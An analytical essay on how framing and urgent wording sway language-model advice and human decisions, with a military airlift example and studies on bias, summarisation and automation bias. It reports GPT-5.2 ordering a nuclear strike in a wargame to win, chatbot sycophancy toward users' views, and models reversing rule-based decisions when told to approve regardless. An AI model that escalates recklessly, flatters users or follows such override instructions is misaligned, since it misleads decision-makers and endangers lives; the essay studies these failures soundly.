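If there is plenty of time, holding steady might give the government a 30% chance of recovering and winning, which is worth 30 points, so it should wait. On the last turn, holding steady is worth nothing because it means certain defeat, so escalation is better. The government's aims and the odds of escalation are the same in both cases, but the deadline has removed the value of waiting. An adviser that changed its recommendation here would be responding to a real difference in the situation, so it would be a mistake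 to call the change a framing effect.

GPT-5.2 reasoned similarly on the last turn of a minerals game against Claude. It was behind, noted that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) also quotes GPT-5.2 calling the risk "high but rational under existential stakes" in another game with a deadline.

Whether such a gamble is rational depends on how bad the disaster would be. In the example, escalation stops being worthwhile even on the last turn if a disaster would lose the player more than 400 points, and a nuclear war would be far worse for a real government than losing a mineral concession. Payne's game rewarded forceful moves with territory and decided the winner by territory, so a model playing to win had little reason to consider deaths, and moves that were good play in the game could still be terrible advice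 for a real government.

A deadline can also be a reason to settle while there is still something to bargain with, but no model chose a concession in any of the 21 games. The ladder included eight, ranging from symbolic gestures of restraint to surrender.

Time pressure would be more clearly harmful if it distorted a model's reading of the facts. On turn 13 of an overthrow game, GPT-5.2 wrote that "existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". A deadline changes the value of waiting, but it is not evidence that the opponent is more hostile, so a model that inferred hostility from it would be making a mistake.

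The remark does not show that this happened, because Payne's prompts asked the models to assess themselves every turn, and a model can name a plausible bias without having it. Overall, GPT-5.2's predictions erred in the opposite direction, underestimating its opponents' actions by an average of 43 points, but Payne gives no separate figure for the deadline games. Comparing predictions made from identical histories, with and without a deadline, would show whether the deadline had distorted them.

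### Urgent wording with the facts held fixed

In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) came close to isolating the effect of urgent wording, which requires adding it to a problem and changing nothing else. They asked each of six models 2,017 questions on common sense, mathematics and science, with and without an urgent sentence, such as one saying that the user was in a big hurry and wanted the answer quickly. They repeated each version five times.

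The urgent sentence usually shortened the models' answers, by an average of 10.6% on the common-sense questions, 8.4% on the mathematics and 5.5% on the difficult science questions. Accuracy changed by no more than about a percentage point on the two easier sets. On the science questions it rose by 3 to 4 points for three of the models, including both reasoning models, and hardly changed for the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that urgency may discourage needless exploration that leads a model to wrong answers.

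This is mildly reassuring, but the questions had right answers and no stakes. Urgent wording might not affect a model's arithmetic but still make it more willing to recommend a raid. The urgent sentence tested here also told models to answer quickly, so the models that gave shorter answers were doing what the user asked.

Urgent messages in other experiments contain even more content. *Under Pressure* (2026) tests small models on a coding task, varies the emotional tone of a follow-up message, and reports measurable changes in behaviour across its conditions. However, the urgent message also states that a system is down and users are suffering, and asks for something that works on the visible test inputs, while the calm message asks for the most truthful and general answer. A model that took a shortcut after the urgent message might be responding to the outage or following the instruction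 rather than reacting to the tone.

A single urgent sentence is also a weak test, because the choice of sentence matters. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) measured how often the factual answers of three small models collapsed under 12 pressure prompts, six written by each of two people. On average, these prompts produced 13 to 29 percentage points less collapse than the study's standard wording, depending on the model. For one model, individual prompts ranged from 22 points below the standard wording to 8 points above it. The prompts applied general pressure rather than urgency specifically, but a tester who tries one urgent line and sees no change could easily have picked a weak one.

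*When Algorithms Meet Ethics* (Westover, 2026) describes an experiment that sounds closer to real advice. Westover put 5,000 workplace dilemmas to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and varied six features of the context, including urgency. The abstract reports that scarce resources raised endorsement of questionable practices by 12 percentage points, but it gives no separate figure for urgency.

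The preprint has problems that make its numbers unsafe to rely on. Its design has 4,800 combinations of industry, type of decision and experimental condition, so 5,000 dilemmas would put about one in each. Westover reports an average of 10.4. Westover also reports agreement between raters for responses described as having one rater each. The paper has a single author but refers to "two co-authors", and it gives the effect in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem as 22 points when the original gap was 50. Even if the data are sound, some of the contexts add facts, such as financial distress, that could justify a different recommendation.

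No solid experiment appears to have added urgent wording to an otherwise fixed military or policy brief and measured how the advice changes. A simple experiment could use the airlift example. Both versions of the brief would state that the airfield closes at 04:00, and only one would add that every minute counts.

### People with less time to decide

Most of the evidence on people concerns time limits measured in seconds. In *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016) gave students an amount of money and a choice between keeping part of it for certain and gambling for all of it. With $78, for example, the gamble was a 26% chance of keeping everything, and the sure option was described as "Keep $20" in the gain version and "Lose $58" in the loss version.

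The table shows how many percentage points more often participants gambled under the loss wording.

| Experiment | Participants | Time allowed | Framing gap with more time | Framing gap with less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical money | 195 | No limit or 1 second | 19 | 34 |
| Real payments | 13 | No limit or 1.25 seconds | 13 | 18 |
| Real payments, gamble also reworded | 52 | 3 seconds or 1 second | 4 | 14 |

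Time pressure widened the gap between choices under gain and loss wording in every experiment. In the experiment with hypothetical money, participants under time pressure gambled less under gain wording (31%, against 40% without time pressure) and more under loss wording (65%, against 59%). But the instructions also differed, stressing speed in the timed trials and money in the untimed ones. The two experiments with real payments gave everyone the same goal and still found the effect, though one had only 13 participants, who each attended four sessions.

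Longer limits do not have the same effect. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Svenson and Benson (1993) in which a 40-second limit reduced framing effects. They suggest that people given 40 seconds may use different strategies from people given one second. In *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, a 4-second limit made no detectable difference, but that check involved only 40 people in two groups. *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* found the same pattern as Guo and colleagues, but notes that findings on time pressure and risk still conflict.

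Researchers also disagree about the cause. Guo and colleagues favour the explanation that framing effects come from a fast, emotional system, which a slower, more analytical one has no time to correct. *Time to Pay Attention?*, based on a preregistered replication with 40 adults, instead attributes the larger effect under time pressure to what people look at first and how they adapt their search for information. If that is right, the word "Lose" may sway a hurried reader because it is most of what the reader has had time to see.

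A commander usually has minutes or hours to decide, and the danger then may be waiting too long. *Communicating uncertainty in risk descriptions* (2020) asked 106 Swedish university students, 32 of them new officer trainees, to imagine commanding the escort of an aid convoy. Twenty people were dying every hour in the region that needed the supplies. The convoy could take one of two roads, and an attack on it would kill 1,000 people. Participants knew the chance of an attack only as a range, and could decide at once or wait for better information.

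Almost half of the participants waited, and many showed little restraint in how long. Waiting could be justified. If better information led the commander to a road where the chance of attack was 10 percentage points lower, it would save 100 lives on average, as many as would be lost in a five-hour delay. But the participants could not know whether new information would change their choice, while the deaths from waiting were certain.

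The convoy problem stated a downside of delay but did not limit the participants' time to answer, so it tests how they responded to information about time. They often hesitated, unlike the participants who made snap choices in the laboratory. The problem does not show how experienced officers would behave. Roblyer's airstrike experiments did use officers, but the request was urgent in every version, so they cannot show what effect urgency had.

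### Do time limits act on models as they do on people?

Hurried people may be swayed by framing because they read only part of the problem. Someone with one second, for example, may not reach the second half of a sentence. This explanation cannot apply to a language model, which processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word, however urgent the prompt sounds. The deadlines in Payne's tournament limited the number of turns but did not restrict thinking either. The models went through the same stages of assessment and prediction on each turn.

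A model's nearest equivalent to thinking time is the text it generates while reasoning, because each extra token adds computation. An operator can limit that computation by capping the length of the reasoning or choosing a faster model. Urgent wording may also limit it indirectly, since urgent questions get shorter answers.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of a deadline with a game in which a model had to find a bomb on an eight-by-eight grid before it exploded. The model's reasoning used up the time, at a rate such as five seconds for every 500 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote less at each step as time ran out. A Qwen model that already wrote little hardly changed. A stated countdown can therefore lead some models to reason less.

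A one-second limit makes people more susceptible to framing, but it is less clear that reasoning less would do the same to models. In Wang and Zhang's voting problem, the gap between wordings was much smaller with visible reasoning, but in Payne's earlier border dispute, extended thinking barely reduced Claude's framing effect. Neither study varied the amount of reasoning under a time limit. Researchers could test this by giving one model the same gain and loss versions with a generous token limit and then a tight one. Until they do, a headquarters that turns down a model's reasoning to get faster answers in a crisis cannot assume that tests at the slower setting still apply.

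## Why models respond to framing

Reasoning at length seems to protect models from framing effects in some experiments but not others, and a good explanation has to account for both results. Models may copy human habits from the text they learn from, or acquire them when developers later train them to be helpful. They may lack the mathematical training to treat two wordings of the same odds as equivalent. Or the prompt may leave out something the decision depends on, such as how bad a failure would be, and the model may infer it from the prompt's tone.

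### Human choices in the training text

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict the next token in a vast collection of mostly human writing. If people who cite failure rates usually then advise caution, a model trained on their writing will also tend to advise caution after a failure rate is cited.

Developers then fine-tune the model on example requests and answers so that it follows instructions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the fine-tuning data of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, to find out whether biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times and measured 32 cognitive biases, including framing.

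Models with the same pretrained origin had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same dataset, which suggests that the fine-tuning data did not cause the biases. On a measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none, grouping by origin scored 0.10 and grouping by dataset scored 0.03. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

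Both scores are low and combine 32 biases, so they are weak evidence about framing in particular. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as training text. The experiment traces biases to the pretrained model, but it does not show that human choices in the training text caused them.

Models may also repeat the answer to a famous problem. When Chandramouli and Gernand let models read cards about the options, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the sure option instead of gambling in 73% and 66% of answers about an outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain", compared with at least 97% in every other scenario. Without the outbreak scenario, their framing gaps with cards were at most 3 percentage points.

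That scenario closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, which many textbooks reprint. But it is also the only one that mentions people dying, and Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which feature mattered. Imperatrice and colleagues found that the framing effect in the decision model Jev changed direction when they edited the textbook problem, which gives some support to the idea of a memorised pattern.

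### Training on what people prefer

Earlier evidence suggested that the later stages of training contribute to bias. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested models from the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families for three biases, including the certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to an outcome because it is guaranteed. The biases were stronger in instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

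Some of these models had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. If raters like answers that match the mood of the question, this training could reward framing effects.

The 2025 experiment complicates that account. Fine-tuning strengthened the certainty effect in T5, from 0.09 to 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1, but in OLMo it moved the score from zero to −0.13, the opposite of the human pattern. Later training can evidently change a bias's strength and sometimes its direction, but not in the same way for every model. The three biases in the 2023 study also did not include gain-loss framing.

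### Gambles without a story

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, removed the story altogether and gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States choices between simple gambles. They used three pairs:

- a 33% chance of winning 100, or a 34% chance of winning 96
- an 80% chance of winning 5,000, or a certain 3,500
- a 10% chance of winning 7, or a 20% chance of winning 4

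In the loss version, participants stood to lose the same amounts with the same probabilities. The models answered each question ten times. The researchers also varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice.

The leading models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much like an agent that cares only about the average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For the conversational models, which included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. Switching between gains and losses hardly affected the reasoning models, but it affected the conversational models strongly, and more than it did the human participants.

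Ge and colleagues measured this with a frame-consistency score:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

p(gain) is the share of answers that pick a given option when the outcomes are gains, and p(loss) is the share that pick it when the outcomes are losses. The formula subtracts p(loss) from 1 because turning gains into losses reverses which option is better on average. An 80% chance of winning 5,000 is better on average than a certain gain of 3,500, but an 80% chance of losing 5,000 is worse on average than a certain loss of 3,500. Someone who goes by averages should therefore gamble only in the first case.

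The score has a weakness, which the second pair of options makes clear:

| How someone chooses | Gambles on gains | Gambles on losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the higher average | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| As prospect theory predicts | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| At random | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always the sure option | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The prospect-theory row uses the values fitted in 1992 and shows the standard human pattern, yet it gets a perfect score. A cautious person who always takes the sure option gets zero, although expected utility theory allows that preference.

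This weakens the comparison with people, because Ge and colleagues treated the participants as one group, so p is the share who picked an option. When that share is near half under both wordings, the score is near 1, even if many individuals chose inconsistently. The model fitted to the human data suggests that people did choose almost at random between losses, so they may have looked steadier than they were.

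The result for the reasoning models is more secure. They usually picked the option with the better average, so neither random choice nor the prospect-theory pattern can explain their high scores. The experiment shows that these models treat gains and losses alike when the numbers are explicit, but it does not test whether they would recognise two descriptions of the same situation. Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, whereas "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same one.

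### What mathematical training changes

To find out what separates the two groups, Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions of three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. In each pair, the version trained in mathematical reasoning made choices closer to those of an agent that maximises its average payoff. This suggests that mathematical training contributes to the difference but doesn't prove it, because the two versions of a model can differ in other ways too.

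Asking for mathematics did not substitute for the training. Most conversational models moved closer to the payoff-maximising choices when they had to give a one-sentence reason, but often moved back when asked for a mathematical explanation. Ge and colleagues suggest that a model without the training may just write more when asked for a calculation.

They also examined Olmo 3 after each stage of its later training. They found no systematic change after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, or after the reinforcement learning that followed. This counts against preference training as the main cause, at least in this family of models. They suspect that the two versions diverge in the first round of fine-tuning, which uses example answers.

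The Olmo pair also suggests that later fine-tuning can undo the effects of mathematical training. Olmo's developers fine-tuned the 7B conversational version from the reasoning version's first checkpoint, and it still behaved like a conversational model. An organisation that fine-tunes a reasoning model to write like its staff papers should not assume that the model will stay resistant to framing.

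Simple imitation of people does not explain these results well. No leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with human choices, and the order of the options influenced the conversational models much more than it influenced people. Human text may still supply the associations that framing acts on.

### When reasoning models still shift

Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the consistent models in this experiment, but it and GPT-5 each changed their recommendations in about a third of the matched sets that Zhang and colleagues tested. In Payne's border dispute, extended thinking barely reduced the effect of framing on Claude. These findings are compatible if the tasks require different skills.

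A bare gamble includes nearly all the information needed to choose. Each outcome is a number in the same unit, each probability is exact, and the natural aim is to end up with more. A model that can multiply and compare can solve the problem without judging what the person values.

When someone asks whether to put their savings into a friend's startup, a model can work out that a 60% chance of success means a 40% chance of failure, but it still has to decide whether 60% is good enough. That depends on how much the person can afford to lose. The prompt doesn't state this, so its wording can change the recommendation. Zhang and colleagues note that most of their scenarios leave out the user's preferences, and that some variation in advice may be justified in those cases.

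The same gap exists in a crisis brief. A prompt might give the odds of an airlift but not how the government weighs the lives of the crew against those of the embassy staff, or whether it would rather act too early than too late. A model cannot calculate those priorities, however good it is at arithmetic. Their absence would explain why the shift disappeared in Payne's mathematical control, where the prompt stated how to value each outcome, although that prompt also removed the crisis.

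Reasoning models can lose some of their advantage even without a story. Ge and colleagues also presented each gamble as a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs, from which the model had to infer the odds. The leading reasoning models moved only moderately away from the payoff-maximising choices, but most of the open reasoning models moved sharply. The consistency of reasoning models seems to depend partly on being told the odds directly.

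### Testing the missing-aims explanation

If framing influences models because the aims of a decision are missing, an explicit decision rule should remove that influence. Chun and Elkins (2026) provide the closest test of this in *The Paradox of Robustness*. They gave eight models nine cases from lending, emergency triage and grade appeals, each with written rules that settled the answer. In one case, a mortgage refinancing required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672, so the correct decision was to refuse.

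One version of each prompt added an emotional story, such as an account of housing insecurity and personal danger. Another added a neutral passage of about the same length, such as a description of a botanical garden. The emotional story lowered the approval rate by an average of 0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval for the change, −1.7 to 1.4). The models could still respond to relevant facts. When the researchers changed a decisive fact, for example by raising the credit score to 700, the models gave the correct new answer 82% of the time.

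The original prompts included instructions to ignore personal stories as inadmissible, which could explain why the stories had a negligible effect. But the effect stayed negligible when Chun and Elkins removed those instructions. When they placed the story among the facts of the case, approvals rose by 2.3 points, a change that could be due to chance.

These findings fit the missing-aims explanation but do not prove it, because a hardship story is not a gain or loss frame, and comparing 672 with 680 takes far less judgement than advising on a military operation. Even with rules, seven of the eight models reversed their decisions when the prompt included a direct instruction to approve the case regardless.

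Missing aims cannot be the whole cause. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, stating the chances of both success and failure removed most of the category changes, although it added no information about what the user wanted. Missing aims probably leave the recommendation open, while one-sided wording pushes it in a particular direction. If so, either supplying the aims or balancing the wording might alone be enough to steady the advice.

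A model can be given more detail about its options without being given the aims of the decision. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, models could read cards about the options, but no card specified how much risk to accept. For Qwen3 235B, the gap between gain and loss wording fell from 69 percentage points to 2 when the model could read two cards, but rose to 10 when it could read four. Across six models and three card limits, the gap was clearly below the experiment's 10-point threshold in only 2 of 18 combinations.

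A direct test would be to ask a reasoning model the airlift question in both wordings, with and without a decision rule such as "fly if the chance of success is at least 70%". If the explanation is right, the model's advice should be the same for both wordings when the rule is included and differ more often when it is not.

### Stories that suggest a value

A narrative can also fill the gap by implying which value should decide the matter. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, studied this with FRAGILE, a benchmark of 24,070 two-option decisions. The decisions come from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Language models rewrote them in three ways:

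- Value-tinted narration retells the situation so that one value, such as security or personal freedom, seems central. A post with a harmful ideology might become a contested idea that opens a debate.
- A temporal slice stresses the short-term or the long-term consequences of an option.
- Narrative vividness makes an option more concrete and immediate, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

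The main experiments used three small open models, which had to answer with a single token. The researchers took the majority answer from ten runs and counted a flip when it differed from the answer to the original wording. They also measured flips after plain paraphrases, which changed the words without adding a frame. The table gives the flip rate for each frame, with the rate for paraphrases in brackets.

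| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Temporal slice | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Value-tinted narration changed answers about twice as often as paraphrasing did. Vivid language changed them no more often than paraphrasing, so the models' general instability could account for all of those changes. These results support the idea that tone matters most when it suggests an aim, because value-tinted narration indicates what is at stake, while vivid language mostly adds descriptive detail. They also fit the finding that emotional stories hardly affected decisions under fixed rules.

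Hwang and colleagues report an average flip rate of 28.6%, which the conference abstract, *FRAGILE*, describes as an average "across diverse architectures". In the detailed results, however, 28.6% is the overall rate for Llama alone. Mistral's rate was 21.9% and Qwen's was 32.3%, so the mean for the three models is 27.6%. All of these rates include flips that paraphrasing alone would cause.

Unlike a paraphrase, the frames also favoured a particular option. The researchers first recorded which option a model preferred, then slanted the new wording towards the other one. The rates therefore show how often a deliberate slant against the model's first choice succeeds. A staff officer's ordinary wording would probably have less effect.

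Some of the rewrites changed more than the framing. In one published example, the original option funds "the immediate needs of the community", while the long-term version funds its "enduring needs", which is a different policy. In another, a child's sacrifice would prevent a disaster, and the value-tinted version calls it "the one action" that will prevent it, ruling out alternatives that the original left open. Both examples received the highest quality score. A model that changed its answer to either might have been responding to new information.

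### Reading the model's internal layers

Hwang and colleagues then looked for where in the models framing takes effect. A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, about 30 in these models, each of which adjusts the numbers. After the last layer, a calculation converts them into a score for every token the model could write next. A technique called the logit lens applies the same calculation to the numbers from an earlier layer to estimate roughly which token the model would favour if processing stopped there.

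The researchers compared the scores for the two options before and after framing, separately for cases in which the answer flipped and cases in which it stayed the same. The two sets of cases looked almost alike through the early and middle layers, then separated sharply in the last few layers before the answer. With value-tinted narration, a modest difference began around the middle layers.

After temporal framing, the other tokens that stood out in the lens included "immediate" and "instantly" in Mistral and "Out" in Llama. After value-tinted narration, they were mostly fragments of words from several languages, with no clear theme. Hwang and colleagues interpret the time-related tokens as a sign that temporal framing activates ideas of urgency, which then draw the model towards the more immediate option.

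The tokens suggest that cause but do not establish it. The rewritten options contained phrases such as "immediately" and "right now", so related tokens could appear in the internal readings even if they did not influence the choice. The clearest urgency words also came from only one of the three models. The evidence on vividness has a similar problem. Llama's readings included "tie", which the researchers took as a sign of ambivalence, but the prompt listed "tie" among the permitted answers.

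The late separation also does not establish when framing begins to act. Cases with a changed answer must differ from the others by the final layer, because the scores there determine the answer, but framing could have begun to act much earlier in a form the lens cannot detect.

To show that urgency causes the flips, researchers would have to remove the urgency signal from the model's internal numbers, change nothing else, and check whether the original answer returned. The researchers' repair method, VALIGN, alters the internal numbers and reduces flips, which is stronger causal evidence than a list of tokens. But it removes general patterns that distinguish differently framed prompts, so it does not isolate the effect of urgency.

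The internal analysis covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning. The answers from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same ranking of the three frames, but outsiders cannot inspect those closed models' layers. In a reasoning model, the wording might take effect long before the final answer, for example when the model first writes down what is at stake.

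## How framing passes between staff, model and decision-maker

By late 2026, language models had become ordinary office tools in the American military. The Defense Department's secure platform, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by early July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). It already offered Google's Gemini, and the department added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that three million people can use the platform.

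Much of this is desk work. Staff can use the military version of ChatGPT with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). Officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

AI also supports combat planning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to identify targets. US Central Command reportedly used it extensively in the war against Iran, getting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. *AI at war*, a newsletter article, describes a chat interface to Maven that can summarise intelligence and generate courses of action, and is partly powered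 by Anthropic's Claude. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports that the military used Anthropic's tools to plan the January 2026 raid into Venezuela, and that the company only learned of this afterwards.

In all these uses a human is supposed to make the decision, but the rules barely address how the advice should reach that person. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover systems that analyse intelligence or rank courses of action. Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* (2026) that the phrase "human in the loop" implies a safety that most deployed decision systems do not provide. Much less is publicly known about how foreign ministries use these tools.

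### From field reports to the commander

Suppose three reports reach the staff officer working on the airlift. The planners put the chance of success at 80%. A patrol has heard shooting near the airfield and found one of the three access roads closed. The embassy says its people are safe for now but have food for only two days. The officer condenses the reports into a paragraph, puts it in a prompt, and summarises the model's answer for the commander.

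Staff can introduce a frame in the first summary they write for the model. An officer worried about gunfire near the airfield might report the gunfire, a closed road and a 20% chance that the airlift will fail. A colleague might report that two roads are open, the airlift has an 80% chance of succeeding and the embassy is running out of food. Every statement is true, but the officer has also left out the food shortage, which affects whether the embassy can wait. The model cannot take the shortage into account unless the officer attaches the original reports or the model prompts for missing information.

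The question in the prompt often hints at the preferred answer. "Should we wait for daylight?" suggests a different preference from "Can we go tonight?" Chatbots tend to agree with a user's evident view, which researchers call sycophancy. A February 2026 Princeton paper, quoted in Washington Technology, found that a popular chatbot's default replies affected users like confirmatory evidence, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

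Sycophancy could make framing effects larger. Brugman's work suggests that a drafter who chooses to give the failure rate may reveal doubts about the airlift. If so, a model could advise caution partly to agree with the drafter. Zhang and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the effect of sycophancy from that of the failure rate itself.

The model's answer can then strengthen the frame by supplying reasons for it. An officer who began with a vague worry about gunfire may end up with three paragraphs on how vulnerable aircraft are during landing. The answer could also weaken the frame, for example by giving the chances of both success and failure and including a question about how long the embassy can hold out.

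The second summary is shorter still. The model may have written that the case is uncertain and that waiting is preferable if the embassy has enough supplies. The officer might reduce this to "AI analysis advises against flying tonight", which turns a tentative preference into a firm recommendation and drops the condition that would have reminded the commander about the food. The commander could correct this by reading the original reports, but the summary was meant to make that unnecessary.

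*Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a student policy memo by Solomon, recommends that a senior official approve a model's output before anyone uses it in a crisis, and record the prompt, the output and a brief justification. This record would preserve how the officer worded the prompt, but it would not show what the officer left out unless it also included the original reports.

Some commanders consult a chatbot themselves. Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, told a convention that "Chat and I are really close lately" and encouraged subordinates to use it for personal decisions too, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Direct use removes the staff officer's two summaries, but the commander's own wording then frames the question.

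### When a model writes the summary

An officer with dozens of reports to read may ask a model to write the first summary, the second or both. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues measured how often models change the tone of what they summarise. Four models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted a framing change whenever the two labels differed.

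The labels differed in 21.86% of cases, averaged across the four models and both kinds of text. For news interviews, the rates ranged from 22% to 26%. For product reviews, they were between 14% and 16% for three of the models and 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, a small model. Without Phi-3-mini, the overall average is about 19%.

Nearly all the changes in the news summaries were to or from neutral, and fewer than 1% of summaries switched between positive and negative. Between 9% and 13% went from negative to neutral, while 7% to 9% went from neutral to negative. If the same pattern held for crisis reports, a summary would be at least as likely to lose an alarming tone as to gain one.

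About 6% of summaries were noticeably closer in meaning to the first third of the source than to the middle third. An officer who puts the gunfire at the top of a long document may therefore give it more weight in the summary without saying it is important.

If two summaries in a chain each independently changed the tone at the average rate, the tone would change at least once in about 39% of briefs. In some of those, the second change would reverse the first.

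These rates are a rough guide at best. The models were GPT-3.5 and three open models with no more than about 8 billion parameters, all much older than those now on GenAI.mil. Tone is also only a proxy for framing. A summary could replace a grim fact about the embassy with an equally grim one about the airfield and still be labelled negative. An error by GPT-4o-mini could also be counted as a change when there was none.

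Alessa and colleagues did not test whether the changes affected readers. They assumed an effect based on research on framing in people, and cited Choi and colleagues (2024), who found that experts accepted models' suggestions without much revision.

### How far people follow a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for both in a military task, but their 9,000 participants were members of the public in nine countries, not officers or officials. Overreliance followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident.

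In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

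When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, skill at the task, knowledge of AI, and attitudes to it.

Both figures probably understate how often people gave way when they disagreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues describe their analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but it includes 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. Given the design, that is close to the total number of easier rounds with any AI advice (about 524 and 1,560). The analysis therefore seems to include people who could not switch to the wrong advice because their first answer already matched it.

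The same problem makes the figures for algorithm aversion hard to interpret. The paper counts cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of their rounds and civilians in 45.1% of theirs. But someone who identified the aircraft correctly from the start and kept that answer would apparently also count as rejecting the advice.

The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Deferring to a well-tested adviser is sensible only if the tests covered the relevant weakness. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the system went through months of security testing before its launch. An officer who hears this could trust its advice more, although a system that protects data may still give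 unstable recommendations.

Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The difference between their task and a commander's could matter more. Participants were identifying aircraft, so there was a correct answer they could check against a guide, and they committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A commander reading a recommendation on the airlift has no such guide and may not have formed a view yet.

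People can also give a machine's advice too little weight and still put in less effort because of it. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), participants responded too weakly to the AI's predictions, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, but they put in less effort when the AI was confident. A sceptical commander might similarly discount a firm recommendation and still skip the original reports.

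An organisation can monitor how often its officials overrule a system. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) treats an official's failure to ever do so as evidence that human oversight is not working. But this check would miss a shared framing effect, because an official who leans the same way as the model has no reason to overrule it.

### A shared bias in numbers

Imagine an officer who picks the risky option 40% of the time under gain wording and 60% of the time under loss wording, a gap of 20 percentage points. The officer follows an adviser's recommendation half the time and their own judgement the other half. The final rate under each wording is then:

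final rate = 0.5 × officer's rate + 0.5 × adviser's rate

The table shows how often the officer would end up choosing the risky option with different advisers. The figures are invented.

| Adviser | Adviser's rate, gain / loss | Final rate, gain wording | Final rate, loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Unaffected by framing | 50% / 50% | 45% | 55% | 10 |
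| Same bias as the officer | 40% / 60% | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Stronger bias | 20% / 80% | 30% | 70% | 40 |
| Opposite bias | 60% / 40% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The adviser that is unaffected by framing halves the gap. The adviser with the same bias as the officer leaves it unchanged, but may make the officer more confident. After reading the loss version, this adviser would agree with an officer who favours the gamble 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the unaffected adviser. The agreement feels like an independent second opinion, even though the same wording partly influenced both the officer and the adviser.

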